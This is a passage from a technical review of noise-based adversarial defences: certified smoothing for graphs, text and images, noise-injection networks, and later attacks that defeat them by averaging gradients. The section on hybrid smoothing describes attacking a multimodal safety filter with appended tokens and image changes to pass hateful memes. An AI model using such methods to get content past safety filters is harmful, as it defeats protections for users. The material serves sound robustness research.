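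The last row shows how unevenly the noise can protect against deletions and additions. With p₊ = 0, the two-class certificate covers r deletions if 1 − p < ½p₋ʳ, where p is the top class's vote share, and r additions if p·p₋ʳ > ½. For p = 0.99 and p₋ = 0.8, it covers up to 17 deletions but only 3 additions.

Edges are harder to certify than attributes, especially against additions. A paper with six links may change class after an attacker adds a few links to papers on another subject. Certifying deletions can still help if the attacker has already added edges. Deleting those edges would recover the clean graph, so if the certificate covers that many deletions, the classifier gives the same answer on both graphs. Noise that only removes edges gave considerably better certificates for deletions. Bojchevski and colleagues say the advantage over uniform flips is larger for edges than for attributes,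 but they give no figures. They conclude that none of their graph models is really robust.

### Noise on part of the graph

An attacker in a social network may control only a few accounts but be able to change them completely. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) addresses this situation by selecting each node with probability s and adding noise only to the selected nodes. The classifier's input also marks which nodes were selected. The noise can be Gaussian or the sparsity-aware flips described above.

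Suppose the attacker changes r nodes. With probability sʳ, the noise covers all of them. Otherwise at least one changed node appears without noise, so the noisy copy could have come from only one of the two inputs. In the worst case, all such copies count towards the top class at x and none do at x′. The top class's vote share at x′ is therefore at least

$$s^r\,L\!\left(\frac{p-(1-s^r)}{s^r}\right)$$

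where L(v) is the guaranteed share under the ordinary certificate for the noise on the changed nodes, starting from a share of v.

This certificate is weaker than the ordinary one at the same vote share and noise level. For images, the method selects pixels instead of nodes. If it selects a fraction s = 0.85 of them, the attacker changes three, and p is 0.95, the certified radius is 0.50σ, compared with 1.64σ when all pixels receive noise. There is no certificate at this s against five or more changed pixels, because s⁵ is below one half. The method can certify a larger radius than the ordinary certificate only if leaving some pixels intact raises p or lets the classifier tolerate a larger σ.

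In Scholten and colleagues' experiments, hierarchical smoothing, which adds noise only to randomly selected nodes or pixels, gave better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than adding noise everywhere (sparsity-aware smoothing on Cora-ML) or hiding selected nodes or pixels completely. They searched many settings for every method. On Cora-ML, the attacker could delete up to 40 attributes from a single node, and on CIFAR-10 it could change three pixels by a total ℓ2 distance of 0.35. Some of the best settings still added noise to 81% of the nodes and 85% of the pixels. Because the selection is random, the gain comes from knowing that the attacker controls few nodes or pixels. The data influence only the flips within the selected nodes.

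The noise can also depend on the graph's structure. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) varies the noise according to which node the model is classifying. For Citeseer, another citation network, the researchers divided the graph into five clusters, then deleted fewer attributes in the clusters most relevant to a prediction and up to 95% elsewhere. This gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than a single deletion rate, with accuracy more than 7 percentage points higher in some cases.

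Their certificate also accounts for the attacker having to use one altered graph against all the predictions. Suppose changing the labels in cluster A takes at least 10 deletions in A, 100 in B, or an equivalent mixture, and the reverse holds for cluster B. An attacker with 15 deletions might change the labels in either cluster, but changing both would take at least 19. Separate certificates would guarantee neither cluster, while the joint one guarantees that at least one cluster keeps its labels.

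The method needs separate noisy copies for each cluster. It did better than the baseline on Citeseer when both used the same total number of copies. But in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, isotropic noise usually did better when both methods could use the same number of noisy images.

### Replacing words

Text has a similar problem to sparse graphs, because most random sequences of words make no sense. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from such noise on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The noise replaced tokens (words or parts of words) with random ones from the whole vocabulary. The table gives accuracy with no noise on the image.

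| Probability of replacing each token | Noise anywhere in the prompt | Noise only on appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 75.7% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 32.4% | 94.9% |
| 0.50 | 3.8% | 88.8% |

The last column is for attackers who can only append tokens to a prompt, as in many attacks that try to override a model's instructions. Adding noise only to the end of the prompt preserves most of the accuracy, but the guarantee no longer covers changes to the original words. The test examples appear to be ones that the unsmoothed filter had correctly flagged as unsafe, which would explain why that filter scores 100%. If so, the table does not measure how often noise causes false alarms on harmless prompts.

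Earlier work has certified text classifiers with several other kinds of noise, including synonym substitutions, character changes and masking. *SAFER* (2020) is one such method for word substitutions. Synonyms should damage the text less than random words because they roughly preserve its meaning. They can also give strong guarantees. Suppose the noise replaces each word with a random member of a fixed group of synonyms that includes the word itself. If "film" and "movie" are in the same group, swapping one for the other doesn't change the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote stays the same however many such swaps an attacker makes.

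The guarantee is weaker if synonym lists only partly overlap. If each word has five replacements, and the lists for the original word and the attacker's word share four of them, a top class that starts with vote share p keeps at least p − (1 − 0.8ᵏ) after k swaps. With p = 0.95, this is 0.59 after two swaps and 0.46 after three, so the certificate covers only two swaps, after which the class still has a majority. It does not cover misspellings, new sentences or words outside the lists. Synonym noise can therefore fit both the data and the threat, provided the attacker also has to use synonyms.

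Randomly changing characters can also provide a robustness guarantee if the defender knows the probability of each change. But the guarantee covers only a limited number of character changes, and replacing one eight-letter word may count as eight. The noise also misspells many words, and the classifier must still be able to classify the resulting text.

A language model could instead paraphrase the prompt, which would produce more natural text. Paraphrasing doesn't give the same kind of guarantee, because the attacker's changes may also affect the paraphrasing model, and the defender has no bound on how much they change its output probabilities. Noise generated by a network for each image has the same weakness. Voting is also harder to apply to chatbots than to safety filters, which give one of two answers, because two chatbot replies can mean the same thing in different words.

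### Certifying text and images together

Some systems read text and images together, and an attacker may change both. Separate certificates for text and images do not give a joint certificate. Suppose a defender masks each word with probability 0.8 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the image, and the top class gets 95% of the votes. The certified radius is 1.64 if only the image changes, and the certificate covers two changed words if only the text changes. If the attacker changes both, the image radius falls to 1.22 with one changed word and 0.64 with two. These figures come from the hierarchical smoothing formula above, with the masking probability as s.

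The hybrid randomized smoothing of Delattre and colleagues also covers other kinds of text noise. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the noisy text and the noisy image. The worst-case classifier then assigns the top class to every text-image pair whose combined ratio is on one side of a threshold. With text alone, groups of noisy texts share the same ratio, and the threshold may have to split a group, as in the graph example. Gaussian image noise makes the combined ratio continuous, so exactly one threshold matches the vote share, and a simple numerical search finds it.

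For the main test, the researchers built 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes. In each one, the filter judged the text and image safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker tried to get the combination past the filter by appending tokens and altering the image. On 100 examples where at least one method gave a nontrivial certificate, image-only smoothing certified an average radius of 3.99, and text-only smoothing certified an average of 3.26 appended tokens. Hybrid smoothing certified an average image radius of 3.76 together with one appended token, and up to 3.07 appended tokens on average. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, hybrid smoothing's average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing.

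The voting rule makes these radii much larger than they would otherwise be. The smoothed filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies receive that label, or about 1 in 22,000. For an unsafe input, the image-only radius is

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(0.000046)\right)$$

where p is the share of unsafe votes. Compared with a majority vote, this rule adds 3.9σ to the radius. With σ = 1, an input with only half its votes for "unsafe" has a radius of 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give it none. The rule makes it hard to hide unsafe content, but a harmless input needs only a few stray votes to trigger a false alarm.

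Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter on 20 examples, alternating between changes to the appended tokens and changes to the image. At the certified limits, about 74% of the noisy copies were labeled "safe", rising to 90% with four extra tokens. The attacker needed more than 99.995%, so the attack failed. (The paper also describes the 74% and 90% figures as the percentage of trials that crossed this threshold, but that would contradict its conclusion that the attack failed.) The experiment supports the certificate, but it doesn't show that the noise alone makes the filter robust, because the attack would have succeeded under a majority vote.

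The comparison with an earlier defence, MMCert, is less convincing. MMCert gives the model random subsets of the text and image. When it kept half of each, none of 100 examples reportedly passed the certification threshold, yet the average share of unsafe votes was 12%. With that average, some examples must have exceeded 0.0046%, so it seems that MMCert was tested against a stricter threshold.

Hybrid smoothing takes about 500 seconds per example on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 for image-only smoothing. Running the filter on 10,000 noisy copies takes up nearly all of this time.

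The method also works for tables that mix numbers and categories. On census data, Delattre and colleagues used a linear classifier with standardised numerical features. When an attacker could change only the numbers, certified accuracy was above 30% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.9, measured in standard deviations. When the attacker could also change two categories, no record had a certificate beyond 0.75. The experiment checked that the method works on such data but did not compare different kinds of noise.

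## Noise inside the network

A defender can also add fresh noise each time the network runs, either to its weights or to its activations, the values its hidden layers compute. A full covariance matrix is much more practical here than for pixels, since it has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image but only 1,024 for a hidden layer with 32 activations. However, the usual certificate covers changes to the values that receive the noise, while the attacker changes the image. Researchers therefore judge these defences mainly by attacking them, and a weak attack can make a defence look strong.

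### Learning the size of the noise

Parametric noise injection (PNI) ties the noise to the spread of the values that receive it. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, replace each value v in a layer with

$$v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

where s is the standard deviation of the values in that layer, and α is a factor that training adjusts along with the weights. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and α is 0.1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.005. By default each layer has a single α, so the noise is isotropic within a layer and only its size differs between layers.

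Ordinary training shrinks α almost to zero, because a network fits its training data better without noise. He and colleagues therefore combine PNI with adversarial training and give equal weight to clean and attacked images. In a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with noise on the weights, α settled between 0.05 and 0.15 in the first four layers, at 0.77 in the fifth, and close to zero in the rest.

They tested the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient sign step while keeping the image within ε of the original. With ε = 8/255, accuracy under attack was 39.1% with adversarial training alone and 45.9% with PNI. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 83.8% to 84.9%. But when He and colleagues switched the noise off in the trained network, its accuracy under attack fell to 31.5%, lower than with adversarial training alone. In a 56-layer network, accuracy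 under attack was 40.1% with adversarial training alone, 46.3% with PNI and 41.6% with the noise switched off.

The trained weights were therefore not much more robust on their own, and in the smaller network they were less robust. Most of the benefit came from having noise present during the attack. This noise might disrupt the attacker's changes or only make effective changes harder to find. He and colleagues rejected the second explanation, partly because accuracy stopped falling after about 40 attack steps.

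### Adding correlations

Colored noise injection (CNI) extends PNI by letting the noise on different weights rise and fall together. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, use the covariance

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^\top$$

where Λ is a diagonal matrix and V has one row per weight but only five columns. To draw the noise, the network generates an independent random number for each weight, then adds the five columns of V, each multiplied by its own random number. A layer with 36,864 weights would need a full covariance matrix of 1.4 billion entries, but CNI needs only about 221,000 numbers. Adversarial training learns all of them.

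The table compares the two methods with noise on the weights, using PGD with as many steps as in training.

| Network and dataset | PNI, no attack | CNI, no attack | PNI, attacked | CNI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 78.5% | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 84.4% | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% | 53.7% | 23.7% | 25.0% |

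Correlated noise raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 3 points, but in the small network it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points. Both methods learn how much noise to use, so the comparison does not hold the total variance fixed.

The attack in the first row took only seven steps. With many more, CNI's accuracy fell to about 33%. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues also tested attacks computed on another CNI network, which avoids computing gradients through the defended network's noise. Neither kind of noise helped against these attacks. Accuracy was 54.1% for CNI, 54.6% for PNI and 58.8% for adversarial training alone, though using a CNI network as the source may have put CNI at a disadvantage. But both did much better than adversarial training alone against a query-based attack that uses no gradients, with accuracies of 48.9% for CNI and 47.2% for PNI, compared with 33.2%.

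### Aligning the weights with the noise

Weight-covariance alignment (WCA) adds noise in one place, just before the final linear layer, and needs no adversarial training. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) derives it from a bound on how much an attack can raise the error rate.

Take a network with two classes. Let f(x) be the activations that enter the last layer, w the weights of that layer and Σ the covariance of the noise z. The score wᵀ(f(x) + z) + b is Gaussian with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). If the noise-free score lies a distance m on the correct side of zero, the probability of an error is Φ(−m/√(wᵀΣw)). An attack that can lower the score by at most Δ raises this to at most Φ((Δ − m)/√(wᵀΣw)). The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the attack raises the error probability by at most

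$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

Input noise adds a penalty of the form wᵀΣw to a linear model, but WCA rewards larger values of this quantity by subtracting ln(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ) from the training loss for each class i. A separate penalty keeps the weights and the covariance from growing without limit.

Correlated noise lets the weights point in any direction without lowering the maximum of the alignment term, wᵀΣw. Suppose there are two activations, with a total noise variance of 2, and w has length 1. With uncorrelated noise, wᵀΣw reaches its maximum of 2 only if w points along one axis and all the noise falls on that activation. If w is halfway between the axes, wᵀΣw is 1 however the defender divides the variance. The alignment term therefore pulls the weights towards the axes, even when another direction would separate the classes better. Correlated noise can have all its variance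 along the diagonal, which makes wᵀΣw equal to 2 for the diagonal w as well.

However, the bound limits only the gap between accuracy with and without an attack, and noise can narrow that gap just by lowering accuracy without an attack. If m is 2, Δ is 3 and the noise on the score has a standard deviation of 1, an attack cuts the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 16%. With a standard deviation of 10, the drop is only from 58% to 46%. In a two-class network, once the attack has pushed the noise-free score across zero, noise cannot raise the chance of a correct answer above one half.

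On real data, accuracy on unaltered images stayed within about two points of the undefended network's, while accuracy under PGD rose sharply. Eustratiadis and colleagues compared correlated noise with what they call isotropic noise. The latter is uncorrelated but has a separate variance for each activation, so it isn't isotropic in the usual sense.

| Dataset | No noise | Uncorrelated noise | Correlated noise |
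|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 21.8% | 42.7% |
| SVHN | 23.5% | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.0% | 37.2% | 48.5% |

These are by far the largest gains for correlated noise among the learned methods. But each covariance was learned separately, so the two kinds of noise may not have had the same total variance.

### How noise hides gradients

A gradient-based attack on a randomised network computes its gradient for one draw of the noise, but the network will use a different draw when it classifies the altered image. What the attacker needs is the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients:

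$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z[L(x, z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_x L(x, z)]$$

Suppose this average is 0.1 for a given pixel, and gradients from single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 69%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. In the linear MNIST example from the first section, an attacker who got every sign right could shift the score by 7.84. Although the classifier is equally vulnerable in each case, the expected shift is only 0.6 with 54% of the signs right, 3.0 with 69%, and 7.5 with 98%.

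Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem stochastic gradients and used averaging, known as expectation over transformation, to overcome it. They re-examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were random, missing or otherwise misleading. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

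- Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not.
- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs of obfuscated gradients might miss some cases, but later papers often used it as a test that a defence could pass. Zhezhi He and colleagues reported that PNI showed none of the five signs.

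Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most random defences have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD. Part of the reason may be that each attack step uses a new random draw, so a long attack does some averaging anyway. The paper tests random changes to the input and, in its supplement, random pruning of activations.

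They also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A network that responds differently to each draw of the noise is hard to attack but often misclassifies ordinary images. Training it with the noise restores its accuracy by making it respond similarly to every draw, but a single adversarial change then works for nearly all draws.

Randomness creates another risk when the attacker can try repeatedly. If an altered image fools the network on 5% of draws, an attacker who submits it 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness in defences wherever possible, because it can help such an attacker and often adds no robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled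 reason to include it.

### Testing the learned defences again

In 2022, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues tested PNI against an attack that averages gradients, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They adversarially trained every network, with and without noise on the weights. ResNet-50 classified 100 ImageNet classes, and the attack on it averaged 25 draws per step. DeiT-S, a vision transformer, classified all 1,000 classes, and the attack on it averaged 5 draws per step.

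| Network and ε | No noise | PNI, one draw per step | PNI, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

PNI seemed to help in every row until the attacker averaged the gradients, and then the networks did better without it. Popovic and colleagues found the same for every other variant they tested, including noise on activations and a separate α for each weight. PNI did improve accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.1% to 82.0% for ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255. It seems to have weakened the effect of adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on such images.

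WCA had already been tested against attacks that average gradients over 50 noise draws per step, but its original results contain other warning signs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 71.2% under a stronger version of PGD, which uses gradients, but only 49.0% under Square, which changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs. The paper says that gradient-free attacks do not beat gradient-based ones against WCA, but it bases that conclusion on a different attack, which changes only a few pixels.

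Raising ε from 1/255 to 16/255 also made little difference. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.7% under PGD and from 51.7% to 48.8% under Square. Square may have succeeded partly by chance, because it makes many queries and could stop at the first draw of the noise that causes a misclassification. That would explain why its success barely depended on ε.

Another of the 2021 experiments points more clearly to hidden gradients. The researchers trained a network without noise, froze it, and then learned noise for its last layer. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.1%, almost the same as without noise, so the noise seldom changed the answer. Yet accuracy under PGD was 41.6%, compared with 3.9% for an undefended network. The noise should seldom change confident wrong answers either, so an attacker could probably have ignored it, built the attack on the frozen network, and succeeded nearly as often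 as without the noise.

In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, the same four researchers (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) broke much of their own defence. They argue that averaging over the network's noise is not enough when the loss is also very uneven from one image to the next, because the average gradient at a point may then poorly predict the loss a short distance away. At each step, their attack therefore adds slight Gaussian noise to 16 copies of the image, computes gradients for 16 draws of the network's own noise on each copy, and averages all 256 gradients. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten steps of the attack.

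| Gradients averaged over | PNI | WCA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.6% | 72.0% |
| 16 draws of the network's noise | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| 16 nearby images | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 34.8% | 53.3% |

The full attack uses 16 times as many gradients as either kind of averaging alone, which may explain part of its advantage. With 100 steps, it reduced PNI's accuracy from 31.4% to 13.7% and WCA's from 58.6% to 37.6%. On CIFAR-100, WCA's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 10.8%.

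WCA still did better on CIFAR-10 than the three other noise-based defences in the study. None of the three uses correlated noise, but they also differ from WCA in where they put the noise and how they train the network. The study did not repeat the 2021 comparison of correlated and uncorrelated noise within WCA, so it is unclear how much of that 15-point gap was real. Neither re-evaluation included CNI, but the earlier doubts about PNI apply to CNI too, because it only adds correlations to PNI's design and its paper does not mention averaging gradients.

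### Noise measured from an attack

The June 2026 study by Preble and colleagues is a better-controlled test of the noise's shape. They calculate the covariance from the differences between activations on clean and altered images. They then compare noise with the full covariance, noise with only its diagonal, and isotropic noise, all at the same total variance. Their main experiments use Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. They train the network without noise and measure the covariance in one layer. Then they freeze the network up to and including that layer, add the noise there, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

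They ran each experiment ten times, with new initial weights each time. The table gives mean accuracy with noise in the second convolutional layer and an average variance of 2 per activation. The attacks may change each pixel by up to 0.16, or about 41 brightness levels. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Isotropic | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
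| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Single gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives 55%, 34% and 24% for AutoPGD at nearly the same strength, but those figures closely match its results for a limit of 0.10.)

Fixing the total variance was important. Without rescaling, isotropic noise did best against AutoPGD, probably because it had the largest total variance. The noise is also very strong. If it is added after the layer's tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, its standard deviation of 1.41 is larger than any the activations could have. That puts it above the level at which Dziedzic and Krishnan found it necessary to train with noise. More noise improved accuracy against medium and strong white-box attacks but lowered it on clean images.

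### The layer matters as much as the shape

The advantage of full covariance depends heavily on where the noise goes. With AutoPGD and a limit of 0.10, mean accuracy was:

| Layer with noise | Full covariance | Diagonal | Isotropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| Second convolutional | 54% | 37% | 26% |

In the second layer, full covariance is 28 points ahead of isotropic noise. When each kind of noise is used in the better of the two layers for it, the lead shrinks to 4 points, and diagonal noise is slightly ahead of both. Much of the gap in the main results may therefore come from testing isotropic noise in the wrong layer. Against the strongest attacks, with a limit of 0.2, full covariance had the advantage in both layers. Noise worked less well in the fully connected layers than in the convolutional ones. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that high robustness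 required noise in every layer, but Preble and colleagues tested only one noisy layer at a time.

### Does the noise need to know the attack?

By default, Preble and colleagues used the same attack to shape the noise and to test it, which assumes the defender knows the attack in advance. Defenders rarely do, but noise shaped with one attack also worked well against others. Covariances from AutoPGD, PGD and the single-step attack gave almost identical results, while the covariance from Square worked less well against strong white-box attacks.

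The defender may not need an attack to measure the covariance, because one measured by adding random Gaussian noise to the images worked about as well as one measured with AutoPGD. Against AutoPGD itself, the random-noise covariance gave 69% accuracy with a limit of 0.04, compared with 72% for the AutoPGD covariance, and 33% with a limit of 0.18, compared with 25%. A simple calculation suggests why random noise works. For small changes, the early layers turn an input change η into roughly Jη, where J is the matrix of their slopes. Isotropic pixel noise with variance σ² therefore reaches the hidden layer with covariance σ²JJᵀ and is no longer isotropic. Adding noise to the hidden layer with this covariance, averaged over many images, partly imitates isotropic noise on the input.

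Isotropic input noise with σ = 0.45 did about as well as full covariance noise in a hidden layer against weak and medium attacks, but worse against strong ones. Combining input noise of σ = 0.25 with hidden noise worked better than either alone. In that combination, full covariance noise had a clear advantage only against strong AutoPGD and PGD attacks.

When the noise was measured from the same corruption as the test, full-covariance noise gave the highest accuracy on nine of the ten natural corruptions in the main results. With motion blur, for example, accuracy was 64%, compared with 29% for isotropic noise and 30% for no noise. Noise measured from a different corruption usually gave little or no benefit, except between similar pairs, such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or brightness and snow.

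Adversarial training still gave better protection. Against PGD with a limit of 0.1, a network trained on 80% adversarial examples got 74% right, compared with 57% for one with full covariance noise. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept, motivated partly by the variability of neurons in the brain.

They also ran a smaller test on a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, with noise added after its first block. At the best noise level for each of two attack strengths, full-covariance noise was significantly better than the alternatives under PGD. The test had only four runs per setting and did not include adversarial training or other positions for the noise.

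### Would the advantage survive a stronger attack?

Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over the noise, or say clearly whether they built the attacks on the noisy networks or on the original network without noise. If they used the noisy networks, single noisy gradients may have weakened the attacks, as they did with PNI. If they used the original network, the attacks didn't use the retrained layers, so a white-box attacker could do better.

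Hidden gradients could also make full covariance noise look better than isotropic noise, even at equal total variance. When the covariance came from an attack, loss during retraining was consistently higher with full covariance noise than with the other two kinds. This noise therefore interferes more with classification, presumably because attacks change the activations in directions that affect the answer. Stronger interference could train the later layers to rely less on those directions, which would be a real benefit, but it could also make the gradients more random.

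It also conflicts with the theory that motivated the study, under which there should be little noise across the decision boundary and more in directions that do not affect the answer. Preble and colleagues take the loss of accuracy on clean images as a sign that they have not found the ideal shape for the noise. WCA is based on the opposite idea, since its alignment term rewards noise across the boundary.

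The Square attack uses no gradients, so it partly tests whether misleading gradients explain the advantage of full covariance. Full covariance led isotropic noise by 16 points under Square, compared with 29 under AutoPGD, and led diagonal noise by 4 points instead of 25. The 16-point lead is well outside the uncertainty of the ten runs, so misleading gradients cannot directly explain all of the advantage. But the lead appeared only at high attack strengths, and at lower ones full covariance did worse than both diagonal and isotropic noise.

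The smaller gap does not show that the rest of the advantage under AutoPGD came from hidden gradients. Square was a much weaker attack, since even the network with isotropic noise kept 59% accuracy, and a weak attack can make defences look more alike than they are. Noise also affects Square, which decides which changes to keep by comparing the network's outputs. Random outputs make those comparisons unreliable, and Gao notes in slides on his work that random defences make black-box attacks harder. If full covariance noise disturbs the outputs more than isotropic noise does, it could have an advantage against Square that an attacker would remove by repeating each query.

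AutoPGD and PGD were more effective than Square against all the noisy networks, so the gradients were of some use. The same was true for PNI, yet it lost its advantage when Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradients. A more informative test would run AutoPGD against each kind of noise in its best layer, averaging the gradients over more and more draws until accuracy stopped falling. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends fixing the noise to a single draw and checking that the attack succeeds, then gradually restoring the randomness. If an attack fails even with the noise fixed, the attack probably needs repair.

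## Noise and accidental image corruptions

Cameras, bad weather and file compression also alter images, but not in ways chosen to fool a classifier. Robustness to these accidental changes means performing well on average over changes that happen by chance, while robustness to an attacker means performing well under the worst change within a limit. A classifier can have the first kind of robustness with almost none of the second. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with small random noise. It classified 92.4% of test images correctly under fresh noise of the same size, but only 0.2% when projected gradient descent chose the change within the same per-pixel limit.

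Adversarial training does not reliably make classifiers more robust to accidental corruptions either. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 29.1% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly, and an ordinary one 39.2%. The adversarially trained network was also much less accurate on unaltered images, which probably explains part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, however, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 81%.

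### The ImageNet-C test

The corrupted images in these ImageNet experiments come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to measure robustness to unexpected changes. The selection is still narrow. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation.

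Besides average accuracy, researchers report the mean corruption error, which compares a model f with a baseline f₀:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Here E is the error rate on corruption k at severity s. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 10% of foggy images and 30% of noisy ones, and a new model misclassifies 20% and 10%. The average error falls from 20% to 15%, but the ratios of the new model's error to the baseline's are 2 and 0.33, so the mCE is 117%, worse than the baseline's 100%. The measure gives a lot of weight to new errors on corruptions that the baseline handled well.

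Researchers still test models on such corruptions, as Preble and colleagues did in a June 2026 study. The main experiments on noise training and ImageNet-C date from 2019 to 2021 and mostly used ResNets, so their accuracies and rankings are not a guide to current models.

### Tuned Gaussian noise and learned noise

Earlier attempts to improve corruption robustness with Gaussian noise had mixed results. Rusak and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise that was too large or too small. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with noise on half of the images in each batch and tried several noise levels σ. The table gives accuracy for their models and for AugMix, which trains on blends of ordinary image edits such as rotations.

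| Training | Unaltered images | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, correlated over 3×3 pixels | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |

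The last column is the fairer test because Gaussian noise is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Training with a single σ of 0.5 added 4.8 points in that column. Training with the mixture in the second row, which uses the same noise levels as the benchmark's Gaussian corruption, did no better overall and was 1.9 points worse on the other corruptions. The mixture helped more against pure noise. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after training with σ = 0.5, and 130 after training with the mixture. The best noise size therefore depends on which accidental corruptions matter, as well as on the data and the certificate.

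Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian distribution with one learned by a small network, the generator. The generator takes Gaussian noise, transforms it separately at each pixel and scales the result to a fixed ℓ2 length. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. In each batch, half of the images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to them. In a second variant of the generator, noise values can depend on each other within 3×3 pixels, as they would in snow or rain.

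Training with learned noise raised accuracy over tuned Gaussian noise by 1.7 points on the full benchmark and by 0.6 points when the noise corruptions were excluded. When training left out noise from earlier generators, accuracy on the full benchmark was 48.9%, slightly below the Gaussian baseline. Correlated noise did better than independent noise on snow but not on average. Tuning σ therefore mattered much more than learning the noise distribution. The norm of the learned noise was also set separately, so its total variance may not have matched that of the Gaussian noise.

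Both kinds of noise training protected slightly against attacks. When an attacker could change each pixel by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, accuracy was 18% for the ordinary network, 28% with Gaussian noise, 29% with learned noise and 59% with adversarial training.

### High and low frequencies

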